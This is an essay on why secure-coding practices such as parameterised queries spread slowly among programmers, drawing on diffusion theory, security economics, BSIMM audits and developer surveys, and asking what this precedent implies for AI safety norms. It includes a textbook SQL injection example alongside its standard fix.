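# The slow spread of secure-coding norms among programmers as a precedent for AI safety norms

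## Secure coding, engineering norms and the argument from precedent

Secure coding means writing software so that an attacker cannot make it do what its makers did not intend. It is part of programmers' ordinary work. The most common mistakes are old and well documented, and several have had reliable fixes for twenty years or more, but many programmers still do not use those fixes routinely. People who work on artificial intelligence are now trying to establish their own safety practices, and some of them look to secure coding for a hint of how long that might take.

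### Vulnerabilities and weakness classes

A vulnerability is a flaw in one product that an attacker can use. A weakness class is the type of mistake behind it, and a single class can produce thousands of vulnerabilities in unrelated products. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps public catalogues of both. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), started in 1999, gives each flaw its own label. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), started in 2006, lists the types of mistake and now includes nearly 1,000 for software. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes a weakness as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities".

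A firm can fix a vulnerability without fixing the weakness that caused it. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, drew on MITRE's records of more than 25,000 flaws to describe how a product's security usually develops. Researchers first find obvious mistakes in the features everybody uses. The maker rushes out a patch that blocks one input but not closely related ones, and attackers then find variants that get past it. Only later does the maker go through the code systematically and remove the common types of mistake. To prevent a whole class of mistakes, programmers need a habit of avoiding them or a tool that does the same job.

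### SQL injection, step by step

Most websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a login page takes a name and a password, and the program assembles its command by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

When Alice types her name and password, the database looks for a row that contains both. If it finds one, the program lets her in. Now an attacker types this into the name box, and any word at all into the password box:

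```
alice' -- 
```

The command that reaches the database becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' -- ' AND password = 'anything'
```

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line, including the password check, into a comment, which the database ignores. The database then returns Alice's row, and the program logs the attacker in as Alice. This attack is called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for it, gives related examples. Input that ends in `OR 'a'='a` makes the condition true for every row, so the query returns the whole table. On servers that accept several commands at once, an attacker can add one that deletes the table.

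The root of the trouble is that one string holds both the programmer's command and a stranger's data, and the database has no means of telling them apart. The remedy is to send them separately:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"
run(query, name, password)
```

Programmers call this a parameterised query, or a prepared statement. The database receives the command with two blanks in it, and the values go into the blanks afterwards, when they can no longer change the command's structure. The database now treats the attack text as a name, so it searches for a user called `alice' --` and finds nobody.

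The safe version is about as long as the unsafe one. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on web security, describes prepared statements in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* as "simple to write and easier to understand" than queries built by joining pieces of text. A programmer cannot use a blank for some parts of a query, such as a table name, so OWASP recommends checking those inputs against a list of permitted values.

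Many programmers have instead tried to clean dangerous characters out of the input, but this is less effective than it sounds. MITRE points out that a filter that strips apostrophes will record the wrong name for a customer called O'Reilly. Keeping the apostrophes, however, lets through the character the attack needs. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, describes cleaning as brittle and hard to enforce at scale, and recommends parameterised queries throughout.

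### Buffer overflow and memory safety

A buffer overflow occurs when a program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory for some input, say 64 characters for a name, and copies in a longer input without checking its length. The excess spills into the neighbouring memory. A skilled attacker can choose the excess so that it overwrites the address of the program's next instruction, and the machine then runs the attacker's code. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), which seven other security agencies co-wrote, compares the underlying error to asking for item 11 on a list of ten and receiving something from a different list. C and C++ allow such requests, but memory-safe languages such as Rust, Swift, Java and Python check and reject them, so a programmer who stays within the language's normal rules cannot make the mistake. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities*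 (2025) rates a move to these languages as the most comprehensive remedy. The move is also a far bigger job than fixing SQL injection, because it may require rewriting the whole product rather than replacing a line with a parameterised query.

### Landmarks

Principles for designing secure systems were in print by 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued, among other things, that a system should refuse access unless somebody has expressly granted it. Hackers published clear instructions for attacks much later. The magazine *Phrack* published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a guide to exploiting buffer overflows, in 1996, and the oldest article that MITRE cites on SQL injection on 25 December 1998. Thirty years after the buffer overflow guide, Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, announced a non-profit that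 wants makers to build safety into software from the start, along with an audio documentary on how memory safety defects have lasted for decades.

| Date | Landmark |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Saltzer and Schroeder publish their design principles for secure systems |
| November 1988 | The Morris worm spreads across the early internet, partly through a buffer overflow |
| November 1996 | *Phrack* publishes "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" |
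| December 1998 | *Phrack* publishes an early account of SQL injection |
| 1999 | MITRE starts the CVE list of individual vulnerabilities |
| January 2002 | Bill Gates tells Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features |
| June 2004 | The popular free database MySQL adds prepared statements, in a test release |
| 2006 | MITRE starts the CWE list of weakness classes |
| August 2007 | Christey names thirteen kinds of flaw "unforgivable", SQL injection and buffer overflow among them |
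| March 2024 | CISA and the FBI urge software makers to eliminate SQL injection |
| September 2026 | Makers of digital products sold in the EU must begin reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |

It is hard to say from what date to measure the slow spread of the norm. MySQL did not get prepared statements until five and a half years after the *Phrack* article on SQL injection, so a programmer who used MySQL in between could know all about the attack and still lack the best defence. The delay that needs explaining is the nearly twenty years between MySQL's prepared statements and the American alert.

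### What counts as a norm

A norm is a practice that members of a profession follow, and expect of each other, without being told each time. Surgeons scrub in before operating, for example, and the rest of the surgical team would object if one didn't. If parameterised queries were a norm among programmers, the first colleague to read code that built a query by joining strings would object to it.

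Knowledge can spread faster than norms. In the 2001 conference paper *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, Litchfield found the conditions for SQL injection "all too common" and attributed this to programmers who misunderstood the problem or had never heard of it. By 2007, Christey could point to about a dozen books on secure development and plenty of free material online, and no longer accepted ignorance as an excuse. The information had become easy to find within six years, although not every programmer had looked for it.

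An organization can write a rule in an afternoon, but the rule may not change how its programmers work. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, quote a programmer whose workplace recorded bugs and fixes in a proper tracking system but gave nobody enough time to check that the fixes worked. An auditor checking for a tracking system would still have passed the workplace.

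A default is what a tool, language or library does when the programmer makes no choice. It spreads as fast as people install the new version. If a library builds every query with parameters, a programmer who has never heard of SQL injection still writes safe code. CISA and the FBI want libraries like this, where programmers take the secure route without thinking.

A norm is probably the slowest of the four, because people have to change what they expect of one another. Some of the best evidence that norms differ from knowledge comes from password-storage experiments by Alena Naiakshina and colleagues, which Ryan and colleagues summarise. Students, freelancers and company programmers wrote code to store passwords, a task where the need for security is hard to miss. When the experimenters asked for a secure solution, the odds of getting one were up to thirty times higher. Many participants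 could evidently write secure code, or find out how, but did not until somebody asked. A working norm would have made the request unnecessary. The settings were artificial, and the request may have prompted some participants to read up on the subject, so part of the effect could be due to knowledge.

The distinction between the four affects how to read nearly any figure on the subject. A class of weakness can become rarer because a popular framework changed its default, even if programmers' habits haven't changed. A count of firms with a security policy measures only rules.

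### The argument from precedent

An AI safety norm is a practice meant to prevent harm from AI systems, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, that researchers or AI developers (the organisations that train AI models) come to expect of each other. The argument that secure coding foretells the fate of such norms runs like this:

1. Fixes for the common software flaws were known and cheap.
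2. Ordinary programmers took decades to adopt them and have not finished.
3. AI safety norms resemble secure coding in the relevant ways.
4. So AI safety norms will also spread slowly, unless something speeds them up.

Whether the fixes were known and easy to apply varies by weakness class. Christey's test for an unforgivable flaw depends on the date, because many others must already have made the mistake and the literature must already cover it. The flaw must also meet two of three further conditions: that the problem is obvious, that the simplest attack works, and that a tester could find it within five minutes. Christey notes that format string flaws would have counted as unforgivable in 2007 but not in 2001.

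The most careful attempt to assess the cost of preventing vulnerabilities is *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, a January 2025 paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It gives each remedy between one and three points for expense, for how poorly known it is, and for technical difficulty. A total of three or four counts as easy and seven or more as hard. Checking input scores three, adopting a vetted library or framework scores six, and choosing a memory-safe language scores eight. The NCSC puts switching from SQL queries built by joining strings to a safer SQL library in the second of these categories. The scores are the agency's judgements from reading the literature, and they assume that the maker applies the remedy at the start of a project. Adding it to a finished product costs far more, and the NCSC gives the example of the Chrome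 browser, which has millions of lines of C++.

Parameterised queries take little work to use in new code. That may not be true in an old product with hundreds of queries built by joining strings, and it is not true of making existing software memory-safe. When a fix takes a lot of work, slow adoption is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how norms spread, so SQL injection is a much better precedent to study than memory safety.

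The claim about decades of slow adoption is empirical too. SQL injection was still among MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2025, which suggests that adoption is incomplete. The part of the claim about "ordinary programmers" has weaker support, because vulnerability records show what products contain, and a product reflects its maker's budget and deadlines as well as its programmers' habits. CISA and the FBI blame programmers' inattention in one passage of their alert and executives' business decisions in another. Zabierek and Lord, who used to run CISA's work on the subject, blame incentives that reward speed to market. If they are right, the record is better evidence about firms than about programmers as a profession, and its lesson for AI would also concern firms.

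Secure coding is a useful precedent for AI safety only if whatever slowed its spread is also present in AI, and no amount of data about software can establish that. One possible cause is that makers pay for precautions while customers suffer the harm. Another is that a good precaution usually has no visible benefit. A third is the number of programmers who would have to change, which is a poor comparison for any practice that only a handful of AI developers need to adopt. AI safety may also lack anything like the parameterised query, a fix that is known to work and takes almost no effort. Where no such fix exists, one can argue that norms will spread even more slowly, since even the easy case took so long, but one can equally argue that a field still looking for its fixes is not yet failing to adopt them. Secure coding is also only one precedent. Zabierek and Lord point to cars and aviation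 as industries where responsibility for safety did shift to the makers, and someone who started from those would expect a different outcome.

Read loosely, the qualifier "unless something speeds them up" makes the conclusion impossible to refute, since any norm that spread quickly could be counted as one that something sped up. The conclusion is testable only if one names the accelerators in advance and asks how much each of them did for secure coding. The usual candidates are education, better tools and defaults, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product causes) and major incidents. How much each contributed is also an empirical question, and for anyone who wants AI safety norms to spread faster, it is more useful than asking whether the default pace is slow.

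## What diffusion theory and economics predict about safety practices

To explain why people are slow to take up a useful precaution, sociologists study how a practice passes from one person to the next, while economists study who pays for it and who gains. Their explanations both give education a modest role, but differ on when the effect of a major incident should last and, most of all, on what liability can achieve. Evidence on incidents and liability can therefore help decide between them.

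### How practices spread

Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a population over time. The best-known account, the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), argues that an obvious benefit is seldom enough to make a practice spread. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. Those men stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point. A navy physician, James Lind, confirmed the cure in 1747, but the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795, and the merchant marine not until 1865. Rogers attributes the delay to rival remedies, which had their own champions, and to Lind's low standing in naval medicine. The navy readily accepted new ships and guns, so the delay was not simply due to an aversion to change.

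Rogers sorts people by how early they adopt a new practice. Innovators make up the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early and late majorities 34% each, and laggards the last 16%. These shares come from cutting a bell curve at fixed points, so they don't measure how fast a practice spreads. In *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, Pfleeger (1999) suggests that innovators in software respond to personal contact and early adopters to published success stories. The early majority wait for good packaging and training guides, the late majority for a trusted vendor, and laggards for an order from a manager or customer. Rogers puts the take-off point at about 10 to 20% adoption, when people start to hear of the practice from others like themselves.

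The speed of adoption also depends on how potential adopters perceive five qualities of the new practice. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than the old one, and compatibility is how well it fits people's values, needs and experience. Rogers considers these two the most important. Complexity slows adoption. Trialability, the chance to try something on a small scale, speeds it up. In a study of hybrid corn, every Iowa farmer who adopted the seed tried it on part of the land first. Observability is how easily other people can see the results.

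The parameterised query does well on complexity and trialability, since a programmer can convert a single query and see whether it works. It does badly on observability, because visitors to a website cannot tell how the site builds its queries, and the safe and unsafe versions return the same rows for ordinary input.

### Precautions whose benefit is a non-event

A preventive innovation is one that people adopt now to avoid something bad later. Rogers (2002) argues in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that such practices spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed. In security, the reward may never become visible. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) point out in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* that the benefit is usually something bad not happening. A programmer who closes an SQL injection hole will probably never learn whether an attacker would have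 found it, and so has no evidence to show a sceptical colleague.

Rogers describes a health campaign in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas that ran into this difficulty. Over two years a health worker called Nelida tried to persuade 200 families to boil their drinking water, and visited 21 of them 15 to 25 times each. Eleven families started boiling it. Nelida explained germs, which the villagers could not see, and local custom held that only the sick should drink boiled water. Rogers also faults Nelida for concentrating on women such as one whom neighbours thought sickly and another whom they shunned as an outsider, so nobody copied them. A software firm would make the same mistake if it trained the one programmer who already cared about security and hoped the rest would follow.

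### How security tools spread between programmers

In 2014 programmers discovered a buffer overflow in X, the software that draws windows on many Unix computers. The bug had been there since 1991. A free tool called cppcheck, around since 2009, flagged the faulty call. Witschey and colleagues note that several older tools could have found it too.

Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill used Rogers's theory to study why programmers don't use security tools, which help to find and fix vulnerabilities. They interviewed 42 professional programmers and asked how they had heard of these tools. Eighteen mentioned a coworker's recommendation, according to a summary in *Software search is not a science, even among scientists* (2016). Six said that management required the tools, six had heard of them at a conference, and only four mentioned their security team. Every interviewee whose employer required the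 tools used them.

Witschey and colleagues followed this with a survey of programmers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists for users of security tools. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about their work on a five-point scale. The best predictor of tool use was agreement with "I have seen what others do using security tools". Each extra point of agreement multiplied the odds of using the tools by 4.5. The corresponding figures were 4.4 for having superiors who expected tool use, 2.7 for frequent training on the tools, 2.1 for having learned about them at university, and only 1.5 for working on software for which security is very important.

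These are correlations, and the sampling makes them hard to interpret. Of the 194 company respondents who described their habits, 130 never or almost never used security tools. The researchers therefore recruited 61 people from the mailing lists, nearly all of them tool users, and pooled the two groups. Any other difference between tool enthusiasts and ordinary company programmers could look like a cause of tool use. People who work among tool users also tend both to see the tools and to use them, whichever came first. The sampling less easily explains the weak link between concern about security and tool use, because one would expect enthusiasts to be more concerned.

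### A base rate for software

Complaints about slow adoption are nearly as old as software engineering. In *Software Engineering* (1979), Boehm judged that practitioners ignored the field's recent lessons about half the time. In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle tried to measure the delay by collecting case histories of more than a dozen technologies, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. They divided the life of each technology into six phases, from basic research to popularisation. Pfleeger reports that technologies took 11 to 23 years, and 17 on average, to go from a formulated concept to the point where popularisation could be considered. Going from a developed technology to wide availability took 7.5 years on average. Riddle's *The magic number eighteen plus or minus three* (1984), a forerunner of the study, has a similar figure in its title.

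The 17 years run roughly to the start of mass adoption. Redwine and Riddle split popularisation into two stages, at 40% and 70% of the community, so it would take longer for nearly everybody to use a technology.

Pfleeger complains that Redwine and Riddle were imprecise about what counts as a technology. Their cases include Unix, which is an operating system; structured programming, which is a way of organising code; compiler construction, which is a whole field of research; and an Air Force regulation, which an employer can impose. An average over such different things is hard to interpret. Some cases were also unfinished. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, lists formal verification and cost models among those that had not reached popularisation by 1985, so nobody could know how long they would take. Redwine and Riddle thought they had too few cases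 to establish a normal duration, and doubted that one technology's timeline could predict another's.

The figures are still useful as a rough yardstick. MySQL's prepared statements came out in June 2004, and 7.5 years after that was the end of 2011. More than twelve years later, CISA and the FBI were still urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection. The adoption of parameterised queries therefore seems slow even by the standards of software, although wide availability is much easier to achieve than eliminating a class of weakness.

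Software security as a whole looks more typical. Locklear sorted the field's 50 most-cited publications into the six phases, dated the start of concept formulation to 2001, and found none by 2019 that belonged to popularisation. Seventeen years from 2001 is 2018, so the field was about on schedule. However, citations reflect what researchers write about, and programmers can adopt a practice without anyone publishing a paper on it.

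### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a simple model of diffusion in 1969:

```
dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 - F)
```

F is the share of the population that has adopted, and 1 − F is the share that has not. Among the people who have not, the yearly rate of adoption is p + qF. The constant p stands for outside pressure, such as an employer's rule or an advertisement, and works the same however many others have adopted. The constant q stands for imitation, which grows with the number of people there are to imitate. Solving the equation gives the time needed to reach any share F:

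```
t = ln[ (1 + (q/p)F) / (1 - F) ] / (p + q)
```

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.3 per year, reaching 90% takes ln(280)/0.31, or about 18 years. Raising p to 0.1 shortens this to ln(37)/0.4, or about 9 years. These values of p and q are illustrative and were not fitted to data on secure coding.

| Outside pressure (p) | Imitation (q) | Years to 10% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 5 | 18 |
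| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 6 | 31 |

The last row is the closest to a preventive practice that colleagues cannot see. Adoption starts almost as fast as in the first row but takes 13 years longer to reach 90%, because each adopter has so little influence on the next. Making the practice more visible or applying outside pressure can shorten the wait. Here, increasing outside pressure tenfold shortens it slightly more than doubling imitation does.

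In the model, everyone eventually adopts the practice and no one abandons it, so it cannot represent a practice that stalls after half the profession has adopted it. Its population is also fixed, but new programmers enter the profession every year and have to learn the practice from the beginning.

### Why insecure software sells

In diffusion theory, slow adoption is mainly a problem of persuasion. Anderson (2001) argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that people often date the economics of security from that paper.

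One of its examples is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The American banks spent less on security than the European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. A comparison of four countries leaves room for other explanations, but it is hard to see how persuasion could explain the result.

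Most software makers are like the European banks, since their customers bear most of the cost of a break-in. Sometimes the victims are not customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but probably not $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

Buyers could still reward secure products if they could recognise them. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) use George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to explain why they can't. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who picks at random should offer about $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot check a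 maker's claims about security, so they will not pay extra for it, and makers have little reason to provide it. Dubious sellers have the most to gain from security certificates, which weakens certification as a remedy. Anderson and Moore report that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those with a certificate from one large vendor.

Software makers also gain from releasing early. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to another is expensive. Anderson therefore regards "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as rational in many markets rather than a moral failing. Strict security would also annoy the outside programmers whose applications make a new platform worth buying.

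One careless programmer can undo the work of many careful ones. Anderson and Moore describe a model of Varian's in which a system's reliability depends on its weakest contributor, so reliability falls as more people contribute. If programming works like this, a product may be much less than 90% safe even when 90% of its programmers have adopted secure-coding practices, and the laggards affect its safety out of proportion to their number.

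Some security technologies also do little good until many organisations have adopted them. SSH, a method of logging in to remote computers securely, avoided this problem because an organisation could benefit from using it alone. Parameterised queries don't have the problem either, because they protect a product whether or not any competitor uses them.

The economic account explains slow progress on memory safety better than it explains SQL injection. A software maker has good reason to put off rewriting a product for a benefit that customers cannot see. A parameterised query in new code takes almost no extra effort, so even a maker that does not care about its customers gains little by leaving it out. A market for lemons also does not explain the behaviour of the students in the password experiments, who had no product to ship and still tended to store passwords insecurely until somebody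 asked for security.

### Predictions

Influences on secure coding are easy to find after the fact. *DASP* (2022), a framework based on interviews with 28 software practitioners, lists 33. Diffusion theory and economics are more useful because they rule out some results.

Diffusion theory and economics both give education a modest role. Rogers argues that mass media are good at making people aware of a practice, but that peers are better at persuading them to use it. Courses should therefore improve programmers' knowledge of secure coding more than their unprompted use of it. Economists would add that programmers face the same deadlines after training. If training alone made programmers write much safer code when nobody had mentioned security, that would be strong evidence against both theories.

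Better defaults should work faster, because the maker of a library decides for everyone who uses it, and nobody has to notice an attack that didn't happen or copy a colleague. Types of vulnerability should become less common soonest where a popular tool changed its default, and persist where each programmer must choose the safe option. If cost is the main obstacle, SQL injection should decline well before memory errors.

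A major incident makes the harm visible for a while. Diffusion theory suggests that adoption will rise among people close enough to see what happened, then slow as the memory fades. The economic account predicts that the change will last only where the maker bore a large share of the loss.

Economics and diffusion theory differ most over liability. Economics attributes insecure software to poor incentives, so a law that shifts losses onto software makers should improve products even if programmers' attitudes stay the same. Diffusion theory treats the problem as one of persuasion. On that view, the law adds outside pressure that helps mainly with laggards, and firms may comply on paper while their programmers keep working the same way.

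The shape of the adoption curve can also help show why a practice spreads. If programmers or firms copy one another, adoption should speed up after the first 10 to 20% have adopted. If they adopt almost entirely because of outside pressure, growth should be fastest at the start and then slow down. Repeated surveys of firms can help tell the two patterns apart, such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which has recorded firms' security activities since 2008.

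## Surveys and audits of what software teams do

The longest record of software firms' security practices comes from audits of companies that already take security seriously. Evidence about other companies comes from surveys in which programmers describe their own workplaces. Both kinds of evidence have obvious biases. But one recent survey took twelve of its questions from the audits, so its results can be used to estimate how far ordinary workplaces lag behind the audited companies.

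### Twelve years of audits

Gary McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess created the BSIMM in 2008. A company that takes part must already have a software security group, a team whose job is to spread security practices through the organisation. Assessors interview about 20 people there and decide which of a long list of activities the company carries out. Each assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time.

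In *Infiltrating Security into Development* (2021), Weir, Migues and colleagues analysed 322 of these assessments, made between 2008 and April 2020. The assessments covered 211 companies, including Microsoft, Visa and Goldman Sachs, with about 675,000 programmers in total and a median of 800 per company. Of the 121 activities then on the list, the researchers studied the 43 that development teams carry out themselves. Of these, 16 prevent vulnerabilities, 20 detect them, and 7 respond to them once a product is in use.

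The average number of activities fell gradually until about 2015 and then rose, although the researchers had expected steady growth. By the final year, companies carried out about twice as many preventive activities as in 2015, and about 30% more of the activities that detect flaws. Increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers chose their statistical tests after seeing the shape of the data. Starting the comparison in 2015, the lowest point in the series, also makes the growth look as large as possible. Preventive activities also doubled from a low base. The shares that Weir and colleagues give for each activity imply that assessments from 2015 onwards found, on average, fewer than four of the 16 preventive activities.

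Weir and colleagues point to regulation and the growing number of attacks to explain why the trend turned in 2015. They also suspect that the early figures reflect a very mixed group of companies. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, a companion paper on security staff by Weir, Migues and Williams, suggests that the keenest companies joined first and less advanced ones followed. That would pull the average down even if no company did less than before. Part of the later rise may also be a side effect of new technology. Three of the 16 preventive activities concern cloud computing or containers (sealed packages in which a program runs apart from others), and companies adopt both for many reasons besides security.

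The Bass model predicts a slow start followed by faster growth when firms copy one another. Outside pressure that increased around 2015 would produce the same curve, which is roughly how the researchers explain it, so the BSIMM cannot show whether copying caused the growth. It does show that companies give practices up, which the Bass model does not allow. Mandatory code review, in which a colleague must read all new code, was among both the five activities that companies most often adopted between assessments and the five they most often dropped. Weir and colleagues take the drops as a good sign, because programmers who have taken on responsibility for security no longer need specialists to police them, but some companies may have dropped the activities without their programmers taking on that responsibility.

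### What companies adopt first

Twelve activities each appeared in at least 65% of the assessments from 2015 onwards, and none of the other 31 appeared in more than 47%. About nine in ten assessments found at least six of the twelve.

Companies also tended to adopt these twelve activities before others. The researchers counted the activities that were new at each return visit to the 70 companies assessed more than once. The share of new activities was 29 percentage points lower among the twelve than among the others, so most companies that used them had started early.

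Only two of the twelve prevent vulnerabilities, while six detect them and four respond to them. In the repeat assessments, the share of new activities was 9 points higher for prevention than for detection, so prevention tends to come later. Weir and colleagues think this is because a company can easily justify fixing a known flaw, whereas nobody can say what a preventive measure will save. Rogers described this problem of the invisible benefit, and companies behaved as the theory predicts, although the effect is small and varied widely between companies.

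The practices closest to a programmer's daily work were rare even in this group. Only 7% of the assessments found a company using secure coding standards, which tell programmers how to write particular kinds of code safely, and 1% found one enforcing its coding standards. Programmers also had little chance to learn from enthusiastic colleagues. In the companion study by Weir and colleagues, the median security group had six people, and at least half of the companies had no network of security volunteers among their programmers.

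### The BSIMM since 2020

The security company Black Duck now runs the study. Its data sheet, *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, gives the 15th edition's results for 121 firms. It lists ten of the twelve common activities under their old codes, and on average 77% of firms carried out each of these ten, compared with 76% of assessments in 2015–20. The leaders' basic practices have hardly changed. The growth has been in activities that used to be less common. Mandatory code review rose from 35% to 62%, and secure coding standards from 7% to 14%. Different firms take part each time, which may explain some of this change.

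Total scores most often fell between 31 and 40 out of 128. These scores are better than they sound, because the list includes everything that assessors have seen anywhere, and McGraw told the technology news site eWeek that no firm had ever done all of it.

The newest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations. In announcing it, Black Duck (2026) reported that nearly 30% more organisations were producing a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a product. The company attributes this to government demands for transparency. It also credits the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and American policy with growth of more than 40% in efforts to streamline vulnerability disclosure. These claims fit the view that outside pressure speeds up adoption, though they come from a firm that sells help with compliance. The percentages are also relative increases, which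 make the change look larger than it is. About 21% of firms in the previous edition produced bills of materials, so a 30% increase would bring the figure to only about 27%.

### A score for ordinary workplaces

Ita Ryan, a researcher at University College Cork, wanted a measure of security practice that would work outside large, security-minded companies. Her *Secure Coding in Organisations* (2024) turns the twelve common BSIMM activities into survey questions. A workplace gets one point for each activity the respondent knows it uses, and the total, from 0 to 12, is its CA ("common activities") score.

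Ryan and colleagues recruited respondents by asking more than 350 popular programming experts to share the survey online, and at least 50 did. They paid nobody, and told people that they did not need to know or care about security to take part. By the end of January 2022 they had 1,100 responses from 59 countries. After they removed people who did not write code often or who failed simple tests of programming and attention, 962 remained.

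| CA score | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 4.7% |
| 1–3 | 195 | 20.3% |
| 4–6 | 340 | 35.3% |
| 7–9 | 261 | 27.1% |
| 10–11 | 98 | 10.2% |
| 12 | 23 | 2.4% |

The 962 workplaces scored 5,503 points, an average of 5.7. The BSIMM assessments of 2015–20, calculated the same way, averaged 9.1. Just over half of the survey's respondents reported six or more of the activities, while six or more were found in about nine in ten of the BSIMM assessments.

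Some of the difference arises because a programmer may not know what the security team does, and "I don't know" is counted as a no in the score. Between 6% and 23% of respondents gave that answer, depending on the question. Even if the true answer had been yes every time, the average would have been at most about 8.3, still below the BSIMM figure.

The individual activities are more revealing than the averages:

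| Activity | BSIMM assessments, 2015–20 | Ryan's survey, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists try to break in | 86% | 32% |
| Security-aware reviewers inspect security features | 84% | 35% |
| Testers try unusual and hostile inputs | 80% | 36% |
| Results of break-in tests go into the bug-tracking system | 73% | 37% |
| Testers check that security features work | 67% | 31% |
| Staff use break-in testing tools themselves | 65% | 29% |
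| Legal and industry rules become software requirements | 70% | 41% |
| Basic network security is in place | 89% | 66% |
| Automated tools help to review code | 72% | 59% |
| The team can change code quickly during an attack | 69% | 62% |
| The team tracks bugs in live products until fixed | 73% | 68% |
| Programmers hear about bugs in live products | 78% | 78% |

Ordinary workplaces nearly match the leaders at handling bugs in live products and responding to emergencies. They are far behind on activities that make sense only for security, such as hiring specialists to attack the product. Ryan notes that a team might track bugs, tell programmers about them, prepare for emergencies and secure its network without thinking about secure coding. Those four activities account for 2.7 of the average workplace's 5.7 points. On the other eight, the average is 37% for the survey and 75% for the BSIMM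 assessments, so the typical workplace does about half as much security-specific work as the leaders.

This comparison is still rough. The BSIMM counts companies and relies on trained assessors, while the survey counts programmers and relies on their own reports. A BSIMM assessment costs money and takes a good deal of staff time, so the companies that take part are probably well above average. Ryan's respondents were volunteers too, and they answered 62 questions on a subject many programmers find dull. If people who care about security were more likely to finish, the real average is lower than 5.7.

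### Knowledge, rules and culture

In *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025) looked at the 863 respondents who worked in organisations with more than one employee and found that most knew the basics. About 93% correctly picked C++ as the language most likely to cause a buffer overflow, and about the same share picked SQL injection out of a list as a possible security issue. Some 68% had heard of OWASP. Recognising the name of an attack is much easier than writing code that resists it, but few of these respondents could claim never to have heard of the problem.

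Written rules were much less common. Fewer than a fifth of respondents to the full survey said their organisation or team had a written secure coding policy. When Ryan and colleagues asked those in organisations which secure coding standards they knew of at work, 45.8% of the 594 who answered said none, and another 23.7% said the question did not apply. The most popular standard, at 11.4%, was the one that the payment card industry imposes on firms that handle card data. These figures show that knowledge of secure coding has spread further among programmers than written rules have among their employers. They do not prove that norms are weak, because a practice can be a norm without being written down.

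The survey came closer to measuring norms with twelve questions about security culture. Ryan uses other researchers' definition of this as a culture in which security becomes "a natural aspect in the daily activities of every employee". Most of the questions were about signs that security was a priority, such as time, money and conversation. For example, 82% of respondents thought they would probably get permission to use a free security tool, but only 52% thought their employer would pay for one. Some 58% said their team mentioned software security about once a month or less.

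A workplace can have a high CA score and still show signs of a weak culture. Among respondents whose workplaces scored 12, 91% said their team gave security high priority, yet 59% spent less than two hours a week on it. Ryan and colleagues see this as a possible sign of box-ticking, where a firm does the minimum that an auditor requires, but they accept that some people may report few hours because security is part of everything they do. The group also had only 23 people, so the 59% represents about 13 programmers.

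Workplaces that carry out more security activities also tend to have cultures that support secure coding. The 2025 study combined seven of the culture questions into a single measure of this support, which had a correlation of 0.63 with the CA score (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Workplaces that carry out many security activities but don't support their programmers are exceptions. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the activities or the culture came first.

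### Programmers on their own

The BSIMM provides almost no information about small teams, because nine in ten of its companies have at least 100 programmers. Small teams matter because large products often contain their code. Ryan gives the example of Log4j, a free tool that programs use to record events. After a vulnerability in Log4j became public in late 2021, North Korean hackers reportedly exploited it to get into the networks of American energy companies.

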